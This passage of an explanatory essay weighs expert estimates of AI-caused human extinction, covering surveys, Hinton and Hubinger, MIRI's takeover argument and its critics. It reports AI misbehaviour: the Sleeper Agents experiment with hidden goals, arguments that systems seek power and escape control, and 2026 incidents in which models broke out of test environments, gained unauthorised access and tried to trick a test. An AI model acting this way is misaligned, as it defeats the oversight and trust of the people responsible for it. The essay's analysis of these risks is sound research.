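To work out the risk of extinction by 2050, a reader would also need to estimate what share of these catastrophes would kill everyone and what share would happen before 2050. If both shares were one half, Carlsmith's original 5.1% would become 1.3%. These shares are made up, but the result is close to the 1.1% that AI experts gave for 2050 in the 2022 tournament. Someone who says 5% and someone who is nearly certain of survival may therefore disagree less than they appear to.

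### Ord, Hinton and Hubinger

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave one of the best-known estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in ten from unaligned AI and about one in six from all causes. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a definition Carlsmith borrows. Ord's one in ten therefore includes futures in which people survive, and most of the hundred years it covers fall after 2050.

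Two statements from September 2026 are much more alarming, though they give about the same number. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped found modern AI, told BBC Newsnight that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" of the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He confirmed this when the interviewer asked. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he personally thinks the chance that AI kills everyone is ">10% within the next decade". Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that he was giving his own view, not the company's.

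Both men were talking about the death of all humans, and their decade ends in 2036. At a constant hazard rate, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year. Carlsmith's original 2021 estimate of 5% by 2070 is about 0.1% a year and includes disempowerment. Hinton's figure therefore implies roughly ten times the yearly risk, and of a narrower and worse outcome.

Hinton did not calculate his figure. "Nobody knows how to estimate it," he said in the same interview. He argued that people have never created beings that may soon be smarter than they are, and that such beings could design viruses, carry out devastating cyberattacks or cause chaos simply by talking to people. Those are reasons to take the danger seriously, but they don't show that the risk is 10% rather than 2% or 40%. Hubinger pointed more to the state of research, writing that researchers have no plan yet for aligning superintelligence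 and are not clearly on track to find one. He later added that the risk from today's models is low, so his estimate depends on much more capable systems arriving within the decade.

Journalists have sometimes misreported the deadline. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger's "next decade" correctly, but the summary above the article gives Anthropic researchers' estimate as more than 10% "this decade". That would move the deadline from 2036 to about 2030. The confusion may come from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and who wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

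Several experts say "about 10%", but their estimates aren't fully independent. Carlsmith thanks Hubinger, among others, for comments on his report, and people in this small field read one another's estimates. People are also likely to choose 10% for a risk they consider serious but not the most likely outcome. Surveys of people outside this circle better show how common such views are.

### The AI Impacts surveys

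AI Impacts, a research group based in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the fourth round. The first two rounds surveyed researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) dates the second round to the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. From 2023, the group also surveyed researchers who had published at four other venues.

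The survey asks about extinction in two places. In one, it asks all respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. Respondents then divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. The median for the worst category was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

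Later in the survey, each person gets one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. All three ask for the probability of something causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause and the deadline, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* sets out:

| Cause named in the question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
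| "future AI advances" | median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 people) | median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 people) |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 people) | median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 people) |
| "future AI advances", with "within the next 100 years" added | not asked | median 5%, mean 14.4% (655 people) |

In both years, the people who got the narrower question in the second row gave higher answers than those who got the question in the first. This is inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end or disempower humanity, so it can't be the more probable of the two. The narrower wording probably brought a particular danger to mind. Answers were also lower when respondents had to assign probabilities to good outcomes as well. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9% in 2023, well below any mean in the table, and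 14% in 2022.

AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It invited 19,874 researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023, and 2,052 (about 10%) replied. It analysed 1,580 of the responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. On the general question (the table's first row), the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, which drew 1,489 answers, the mean was 18.2%. About 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The Hungarian news site Portfolio has the fullest press account of the survey.

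The median on the general question doubled in a year, but the rest of the data suggest that opinion changed less than that. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% as soon as the share of people giving at least 10% passes one half. In 2023 that share was between 41% and 51%, depending on the question. The means moved much less. The three 2023 means, weighted by the number of answers, average 16.6%, compared with 18.2% in the following round.

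Researchers also gave these answers before nearly two years of rapid AI progress. AI Impacts believes that people at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which it drew its sample. Their views are therefore hard to infer from the survey.

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. Among respondents who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. A typical respondent seems to think AI will probably go well but could go extremely badly.

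### Disputes over the surveys

#### Low response

Nine in ten of the researchers invited in 2024 did not respond. If people who worry about AI are more likely to answer a survey about it, the results will overstate how worried researchers are. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, addresses this concern in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, using data from 2023, when the response rate was 15%. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

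A normal response rate can still produce a biased sample, so her other points matter more. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Respondents were paid, which should attract people with no strong feelings about the topic. About 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so few people can have quit in annoyance when extinction came up.

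The best evidence against selection bias comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Worry about extinction is very unlikely to have drawn them to the survey, and their median was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Only about 10% of respondents reported a particular interest in the subject. Grace also found that people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond and tended to give higher risks, so the survey may understate concern in that respect.

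Her reply is convincing about the 2023 median, but it applies less to the mean, which a minority of very worried people can raise, or to the 2024 round, which had a lower response rate. If only 25% of all the researchers invited in 2024 would give a probability of 10% or more, compared with 51% of those who responded, then people who hold that view must have been about three times as likely to respond as people who don't. That would be a much stronger effect than the demographic ones Grace measured. Women, for example, responded at about two thirds of the average rate. But opinions may affect participation more than demographics do.

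*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of another possible selection effect, in which surveys contain too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. These researchers may expect AI to become powerful sooner, but it isn't obvious whether that makes them more or less afraid of it.

Even on the least favourable assumptions, about 760 published AI researchers gave a probability of at least 10% in the 2024 round. Grace says the surveys were partly meant to test the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about this, and this result refutes it.

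#### What people mean by 5%

Some respondents may write "5%" when they mean that something is very unlikely. This is a serious objection because, in an experiment on the public, a change of format cut the median estimate to 1 in 15 million. The new format included examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning.

AI Impacts answers that a person who believes the risk is one in a million, and feels obliged to use a whole number, would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 25% or 50%, which are too high to all be rounded from a tiny number. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures. If careful thought revealed that the true answer was one in a million, their figures should be much lower.

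This rules out the idea that the answers are rounding errors, but it doesn't show that they are well calibrated. Showing people a list of lightning strikes and other rare accidents may lower their answers, and giving them a blank box for a percentage may raise them. Nobody knows which format gives the more accurate result. Grace accepts that the researchers' forecasts often differ depending on how the question is framed, and treats them as rough estimates.

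#### Extinction and disempowerment in one question

The three direct questions group permanent disempowerment with extinction, so the answers don't show how many researchers expect people to die, as Grace concedes. She chose the broader wording because she was interested in anything that amounts to the end of humanity, but she sees some evidence that respondents put only a small part of their probability on literal extinction. Several wrote about other outcomes in their comments, and in her experience AI researchers more often worry about something other than extinction.

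This is the most damaging criticism for anyone asking whether humans will survive past 2050, because no improvement in the sample would resolve it. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament, who were asked about extinction separately, gave it a 3% chance by 2100. Headlines that report a 10% or 18% chance of extinction from the AI Impacts data misstate what AI Impacts asked.

#### The 3% who named existential risk

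Portfolio reports that in a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. Critics can reasonably ask how this fits with a survey in which half of the researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 10% or more.

Part of the answer is that the two questions differ. A person can think a disaster 10% likely and still name misinformation first, because it is already happening. The AI Impacts survey has the same pattern. In 2024, 83% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% said so of powerful AI with badly set goals. AI Impacts also criticises the larger study's method. That study had a 4% response rate, chose whom to invite by criteria that Grace considers unclear, and seems to have excluded a fifth of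 the completed surveys.

This doesn't entirely remove the tension. In the AI Impacts sample, 26% of researchers gave a probability of 25% or more. Someone who acted on a one-in-four chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses control would presumably name it as a main concern, so many more than 3% of researchers should have done so. Either the two samples differ a great deal, or quite a few respondents don't firmly believe their high numbers. A probability given in a survey, without consequences, may be weaker evidence of belief than the concerns people raise unprompted.

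### Samples of people close to the subject

People who work on the danger give higher estimates. A February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in the field of existential risk found a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34% for the risk by 2100. These figures are among the highest from any survey of specialists, but the typical respondent still thought it more likely that humans would survive and remain in control.

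These leaders know the arguments well, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also chose their careers because they thought the risk was high. The AI Impacts data help somewhat to separate the effect of knowing the arguments from the effect of selection. If knowing the arguments were enough to raise an estimate from 10% to 25%, ordinary AI researchers who had thought hard about the subject should be far more worried than their colleagues, but they are only slightly more worried. Selection probably explains most of the gap. The Harvard audience from Kestin and Soares, whose mean answer was 50.5%, is a more extreme case.

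The same caution applies to interviews. In September 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published conversations with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at no less than 10%, which he called absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared it to a coin toss. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those who agreed mostly had something to say, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews are good evidence that some insiders hold these views, but not of how many do.

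*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a larger project with a more formal design, asked 272 experts in AI and its governance how much harm each risk on a list could do within five years. The 826 traceable invitations produced 163 completed surveys, and the other respondents came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. All had to have at least two years of relevant experience or several publications, which keeps out casual participants but does not make the group representative.

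NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports, evidently from this study, that the experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI in the next five years if no further safeguards were added. NDTV places this directly after Hinton's 10%, but the two figures are for different outcomes. Catastrophic harm here means more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Carlsmith gives the cost of Hurricane Katrina as about $160 billion, so one very bad accident could meet the definition without threatening humanity.

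Surveys with vaguer questions are even harder to use, because a person could call a risk "very plausible" at 5% or at 60%. The news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers in early October 2026 about AI that improves itself. According to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% somewhat plausible. In the same survey, 48.5% expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long term, and 9.7% expected an extremely bad one.

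### Why the experts disagree

Severin Field looked for the source of these disagreements in his 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He found that they fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people may be unable to control. Of the respondents, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea, which underlies Carlsmith's argument, that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival. The experts who were least worried were the least familiar with such concepts.

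Field takes this as a sign that safety researchers need to explain their ideas better. Unworried participants might become more worried if they knew the arguments, or they might have heard the general idea, found it unconvincing and never learned the vocabulary. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations. An experiment that explained the concepts to a random half of the participants would be more informative.

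*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests the same division. In 2023, 54% of the researchers who read a summary of the alignment problem called it very important or one of the most important problems in AI, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in the field. 82% thought it likely or very likely that some advanced AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. But respondents considered taking actions to attain power the least likely of the eleven traits listed, and it was the only one to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance.

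So the typical researcher agrees with much of what Carlsmith says about how hard it is to control a system's goals, but doubts that the resulting systems would try to gain power. If that doubt is right, his fourth premise should be well below 65%, and cutting it to 20% would lower his 2021 total to 1.6%. However, the survey asked only whether at least some leading systems would act this way, and a single capable system might be enough.

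## The view that extinction is the likely outcome of superhuman AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that almost any superhuman AI would try to gain power and that nobody would survive it, though the typical AI researcher doubts that advanced systems would seek power. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the best-known case for expecting extinction. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied the problem for two decades, and Soares is its president. MIRI's *The Problem*, published online in February 2025, makes the same argument. In it, the institute's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not respond soon and aggressively.

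Yudkowsky has been this pessimistic for years. In a post on 1 April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy and wrote that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). The alignment problem is how to give AI systems the aims that their makers intend. The book is slightly more hopeful, since its purpose is to persuade decision-makers to stop work on superhuman AI in time.

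### What the claim assumes

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI (quoted in LessWrong's *IABIED*, 2025). The book leaves open the possibility that people could one day build it safely. MIRI thinks safe designs exist in principle, but that finding one could easily take several generations of researchers. It wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence until one is found.

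MIRI's figure of over 90% assumes instead that governments fail to act, so it already allows for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence. Someone who accepted 90% but thought governments had a 40% chance of stopping the work for good would put the overall risk at 0.6 × 90%, or 54%. In September 2026 Soares told CNN that everyone dying was "the most likely outcome", which leaves some room for a ban to succeed.

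Some critics doubt that anyone will build superintelligence soon. MIRI expects AI systems to improve themselves, with each improvement speeding up the next. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that existing systems can improve parts of themselves. AlphaEvolve, for example, can propose changes to algorithms that developers use to train its own language model. But he thinks this falls far short of self-improvement that continues without people. He compares it to the attempt to make living cells from ordinary chemicals. In seventy years, biologists have produced many of the components but still can't get them to sustain one another. He also asks what measure of error a machine could have minimised to discover calculus or evolution.

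If Klainerman is right, the book's thesis could still be true, but it would have little bearing on whether people survive to 2050. MIRI disagrees mainly because human ability looks like an arbitrary place for progress to stop. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of human brains, whereas developers can often give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. These are good reasons to think that AI can surpass people, but they are little help in predicting when.

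### What the authors say about dates

Yudkowsky and Soares decline to name a year. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the book's website, they distinguish easy predictions from hard ones. The physicist Leo Szilard could warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, but he could not have known that the first one would be ready to test in six years. They say that nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, because that is the same kind of hard prediction.

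They do think people should distrust forecasts that put superhuman AI far away. In 2021 the community on the prediction website Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. Its estimate moved to 2037 in 2022 and to 2033 in 2023. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. These forecasts all erred by expecting progress too late, but forecasts can also expect it too early. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* mentions that fusion power has been "twenty years away" for fifty years.

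MIRI does give a rough range for when superhuman AI might arrive. In *The Problem*, it says it would be uncomfortable ruling out superhuman AI within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* gives a similar range. Two decades from February 2025 is February 2045, so MIRI expects the danger to arrive before 2050 unless somebody prevents it.

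### Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them

The argument begins with how developers make AI. A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that turn an input into an output. To train it, developers show it an example, measure how far its output is from the one they want, and use an algorithm called gradient descent to adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Developers write the algorithm and choose the examples, but they don't write the rules that the finished network follows. In *Resources for Chapter 2*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as "grown, not crafted", and warn that they violate many assumptions people make about ordinary software. If a grown system has a bad goal, programmers can't find and delete a line of code that contains it.

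One objection is that researchers are learning to read these networks through mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out which parts of a network produce which behaviour. MIRI concedes that the field has made some real progress, but quotes two interpretability researchers, Leo Gao of OpenAI and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, agreeing in June 2024 that people do not understand how neural networks work.

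Two-year-old quotations are weak support in a field that moves this quickly, but MIRI's other reply does not depend on them. MIRI argues that good tools would not be enough, because the planning that makes a system dangerous also makes it useful. What looks like power-seeking in one setting would count as "good hustle" in another, so there is no separate bad part to remove. If developers rejected every version of a model that had dangerous-looking thoughts, they might only select for versions whose dangerous thoughts are harder to see.

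Interpretability could still be useful. With a tool that reliably detected deception, developers would know when to stop, even if the tool couldn't repair the model. MIRI replies that a cautious company can stop, but its less cautious competitors will carry on. This part of the disagreement is more about how companies and governments will behave than about neural networks.

### Training does not reliably fix the goals

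MIRI says a system has a "goal" if it persistently pushes the world towards a particular outcome, whether or not it feels or wants anything. The chess program Stockfish has a goal in this sense, since it always plays to win and finds another plan when its opponent blocks one. MIRI expects AI systems to become more like this as companies train them for long projects, because a months-long project will run into obstacles and only a system that keeps working around them will finish.

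Developers then have to choose a goal that would be safe for a very powerful system to pursue (outer alignment) and get that goal into the system (inner alignment). MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training. The institute compares this to a tiger that has learned not to eat its trainer. The tiger associates certain actions with certain results but has not come to care whether the trainer lives.

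Proponents of this view often cite human evolution as evidence. Natural selection favoured a single result, passing on genes, and it produced people who like sugar and fat. For most of human history, sugar and fat were good signs of nutritious food, but then people invented junk food. By analogy, an AI system that behaves well in training may be pursuing a goal that merely coincided with good behaviour there, and it may behave badly in pursuit of that goal once it has more options.

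*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that this analogy is out of date. People once had to reason from evolution because no advanced AI existed, but researchers can now train a model and watch how it behaves in situations unlike its training. The paper holds that even poor evidence of this kind is much better than a comparison with natural selection. Selective breeding may also be a closer comparison. Breeders who want gentle dogs watch how each litter behaves and choose the parents accordingly, and they have been fairly successful.

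In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to people who hope that AI will develop something like human kindness. They argue that friendship and honesty were only one way to solve particular problems early humans faced. Most evolved animals did not arrive at the human solutions, so Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason why gradient descent would, even in an identical environment. This is a good answer to anyone who expects kindness to appear by itself, but it is weaker against the breeding comparison, because developers, like breeders, select for kindness on purpose.

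MIRI responds to the good behaviour of current models by arguing that a system can give the right answers on an ethics test without having the values behind them. It cites Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment of January 2024, in which a model hid secret instructions from its evaluators and reasoned, though poorly, about when to lie to them. The researchers had planted those instructions themselves, so the experiment is evidence that testing can miss a hidden goal, but much weaker evidence that ordinary training creates one.

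### Most goals leave no room for humans

Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if superintelligent systems use the world's resources for goals that have nothing to do with people, "we tend to die as a side effect". MIRI lists several ways such a system could cause people's deaths. People need air, water, sunlight and food, which a machine could use as matter or energy for something else. The system would also have a reason to get rid of people, because they could build a second superintelligence with different goals. And if machines build more machines at an exponential rate, their waste and heat could make the Earth uninhabitable within months. MIRI does not claim to know what the system's goals would be but argues, like Carlsmith, that power helps with almost any goal.

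Some optimists answer with comparative advantage, the economic principle that someone who is better at everything can still gain by trading with someone who is worse. MIRI replies that this fails when one side gains more by overpowering the other than by trading with it. In an invented example, a worker makes goods worth 10 a day, and the land and energy that keep the worker alive could instead run computers that make goods worth 50. An AI that could only trade with the worker or leave the worker alone would gain by trading, but one that could take the land and energy would gain 40 a day more by doing so. MIRI's own example is horses, most of which people stopped keeping once they had cars.

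An AI might keep people around because it liked them a little, as people kept some horses. If it controlled the resources of whole galaxies, a billionth of them would be enough for everyone to live well. I think this is the best objection to the claim that everyone dies, since someone can raise it while accepting nearly everything else in the argument. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares accepts that an AI that enjoyed having humans around wouldn't kill them, but says nobody knows how to build one. Huntington's (2026) medical journal review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's related point that the qualities people hold dear are "not maximally useful", so a machine would have them only if somebody worked to put them there.

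*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* gives a longer reply. It argues that an AI probably wouldn't pick up preferences from everything mentioned in its training data, and that humans may do so because of their tribal past. If the AI did pick up a small preference for "free people getting what they want", its other preferences would distort it. The AI might edit people into a form it liked better, much as conservationists might remove the cruellest parasites from nature. It might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

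The authors offer these examples as illustrations, and they don't expect any AI to go down this path. In several of the examples, people are still alive at the end. For instance, an AI that holds humanity to the values of the 2020s forever has disempowered people without killing them. The examples make a strong case that a slightly caring AI could produce a terrible future, but a weaker case that it would cause human extinction.

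### There is no second attempt

Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail and correcting the fault. MIRI thinks this stops working at superintelligence. A system too weak to take over has good reason to behave well whatever its goals are, so its good behaviour is little evidence of how it would act if it could take over. Developers could find that out only by giving it the chance, and if it did take over, they could not try again. MIRI compares tests on weaker systems to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to see whether they would abuse great power.

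The authors also doubt that anyone would know which system was the dangerous one. Transformer's *Book Review*, which criticizes the book, quotes its image of companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the last, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top.

This step is most convincing if AI passes quickly from harmless to overwhelming. MIRI wrote in *The Problem* that AI vastly outstrips people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, a defender offered to soften this claim to say that humans usually can't compete for more than a handful of years after AI becomes competitive with them. A critic replied that the change would substantially complicate the argument that AI would take over. If AI systems stay near human level for some years,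 people can study their failures, tighten security, and use some of the systems for defence.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, challenges one reason for expecting a jump in AI abilities. In the "sharp left turn" scenario, an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields, but the methods that kept it safe do not. Human abilities did leap ahead after a very long period of slow evolution. Pope attributes this pattern to the fact that animals learn a great deal during their lives but pass on almost none of it, so each generation starts with only slightly different inherited traits. AI training doesn't discard learning in this way, so Pope argues that the human leap is a poor guide to what AI will do.

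MIRI cites the board game Go as evidence that AI can improve quickly. Within a year, AI went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and was better than any human three days later. Go is well suited to fast progress, however, because a computer can play itself millions of times and every game has a clear winner. MIRI also expects weak AI systems to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, which suggests at least some period in which people can work with flawed systems that are not yet lethal. The institute doubts that people could use this period to have AI solve the alignment problem, because they would have to trust the work of unaligned systems.

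### Whether the argument supports near-certainty

If the four steps were separate requirements, each would need a probability of about 97.4% for the product to reach 90%. MIRI responds that many different paths lead to catastrophe, and that a superintelligence could attempt several takeover plans at once and would need only one to work. This supports the claim that a hostile system would win. It gives less support to the claim that training leaves a system with the wrong goals, which the rest of the argument depends on.

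Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book lacks the evidence its title would lead a reader to expect, and, as their own title implies, that nobody could test the story it tells. (They run an AI company, Mechanize, so they have a commercial interest in the question.)

*A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends the book's policy with a more modest claim. It argues that it is hard to be more than 90% confident in every assumption optimists make, so a race to superintelligence has at least a 10% chance of ruining the world. The philosopher William MacAskill, who had criticised the book, correctly answered that the book does not argue for a 10% chance of ruin. He added that he knew of nobody who put the risk at 10% and also thought a global moratorium was the only viable way to reduce it. Someone convinced only by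 the modest claim may still want AI development to stop, but their estimate of the risk is closer to Hinton's than to Yudkowsky's.

### Others who give high estimates

Hinton's own estimates have varied. MIRI quotes him as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was more than 50%. On another occasion he said he would use 10% over twenty years if he were advising governments, so some of his lower figures may be ones he considers reasonable to present to others. Jan Leike, who later resigned from OpenAI over its neglect of safety, said in August 2023 that the probability was between 10% and 90%.

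Jacob Coxon made the statement that drew the most attention. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that the people who develop AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express fear in private. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), his main concern was AI that improves itself, which he expected to produce superhuman systems able to "acquire real power and resources". Klainerman reports that Coxon's posts had over 170 million views within days.

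The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon called the two companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they operate under, but not fake. This was a narrower criticism than many readers assumed. To people who suspected a publicity stunt, he replied that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he would have had to wait only two more months. His leaving early removes an obvious motive for exaggeration, though it doesn't make him right. The writer Cal Newport is unimpressed by such warnings. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he remembers hearing of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away.

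Coxon gave no probability in that claim, and "could kill us all" is compatible with 5% as well as 95%. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, but put his own estimate at more than 10% within the next decade, which is only a lower bound. The post and Hubinger's reply are evidence that people inside the companies are afraid, but not that they think extinction is likely.

Palisade Research's interviews, which followed Coxon's resignation, contain more of this testimony. The non-profit recorded 22 and has so far published twelve, according to SMARTmania. Geoffrey Irving, who gave the highest figure, about one half, also thinks calls for a coordinated slowdown are too timid. In his view, the companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another, and each could stop alone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to have almost godlike power and thinks probably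 nobody would control it. He says this is as dangerous as it sounds, but SMARTmania gives no figure from him.

Neel Nanda gave his lower figure of 10% as a minimum, so it does not show whether he thinks extinction is more likely than survival. He says he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not believe his work directly reduces the risk. Jeffrey Ladish, the only person from Anthropic in the published series, left the company because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

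Palisade itself says that it broadly agrees with Coxon. It admits that its interviewees are not a representative sample, but even among them the reported estimates range from at least 10% to about 50%, well below the 90% that MIRI's leaders give.

### The break-ins of 2026

Many of those who warn of extinction point to the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. PBS reports that both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. NDTV cites the attack by OpenAI's agents as a sign that the world is already moving towards the dangerous scenarios. According to SMARTmania, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the episode. The incidents matter to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument mainly because capable systems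 pursued a goal in ways their developers had not intended and got past barriers meant to contain them. But the OpenAI agents were mostly trying to trick a test, people found out, and the companies were able to respond, so this failure allowed a second attempt. Klainerman's objection still applies, since breaking into a computer doesn't show that a system can keep improving itself. Other critics, quoted by Scripps News, see a wide gap between hacking and physically killing people. Soares answers that he is worried about much more capable AI that could start with almost nothing and develop its own weapons. On that view, the incidents are evidence about how well companies control their current systems, and only indirect evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

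## The view that no reliable probability can be given

Soares thinks extinction is the most likely outcome, while the superforecasters of 2022 put the risk of extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.03%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should disregard both estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that nobody has good grounds for any such figure, and that expressing a guess as a percentage makes it look like a measurement. In September 2026, with Hubinger's ">10%" in the news, they republished the essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new preface, they call the latest estimates no more rigorous than those of 2024.

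They object to governments using extinction forecasts to decide policy, a narrower claim than the titles suggest. Their reason is that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a reason they can examine. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, they write, people would ask for the evidence before doing anything about it. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and they approve of putting numbers on most predictions. Narayanan himself advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

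### What could justify a number

Most estimates of risk come from past frequencies. A car insurer looks at the accidents of similar drivers, and its estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts as similar. Such a set of past cases is called a reference class, and choosing one is harder for political events. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Philip Tetlock, a co-organiser of the 2022 tournament, on whether Greece would leave the euro. No country had left by 2015, but a forecaster could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

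People have suggested estimating the probability of extinction from AI by comparison with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, or accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. They accept that such comparisons can offer qualitative insight, but a forecaster's estimate would depend almost entirely on which one they chose.

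A forecaster without past cases could still work from a tested model of the process. For asteroids, astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of observed small ones, and data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No similar model exists for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but this doesn't address whether people would keep control. Carlsmith's estimate looks like a model because he multiplies the probabilities of six premises, but each probability is a judgement.

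Even a good model might be wrong, and for small risks that possibility can matter more than the model's estimate. Suppose a model puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the risk would be 1%. That possibility alone contributes 0.001 × 1%, or one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the model's estimate and depends on two numbers that can't be derived from the model.

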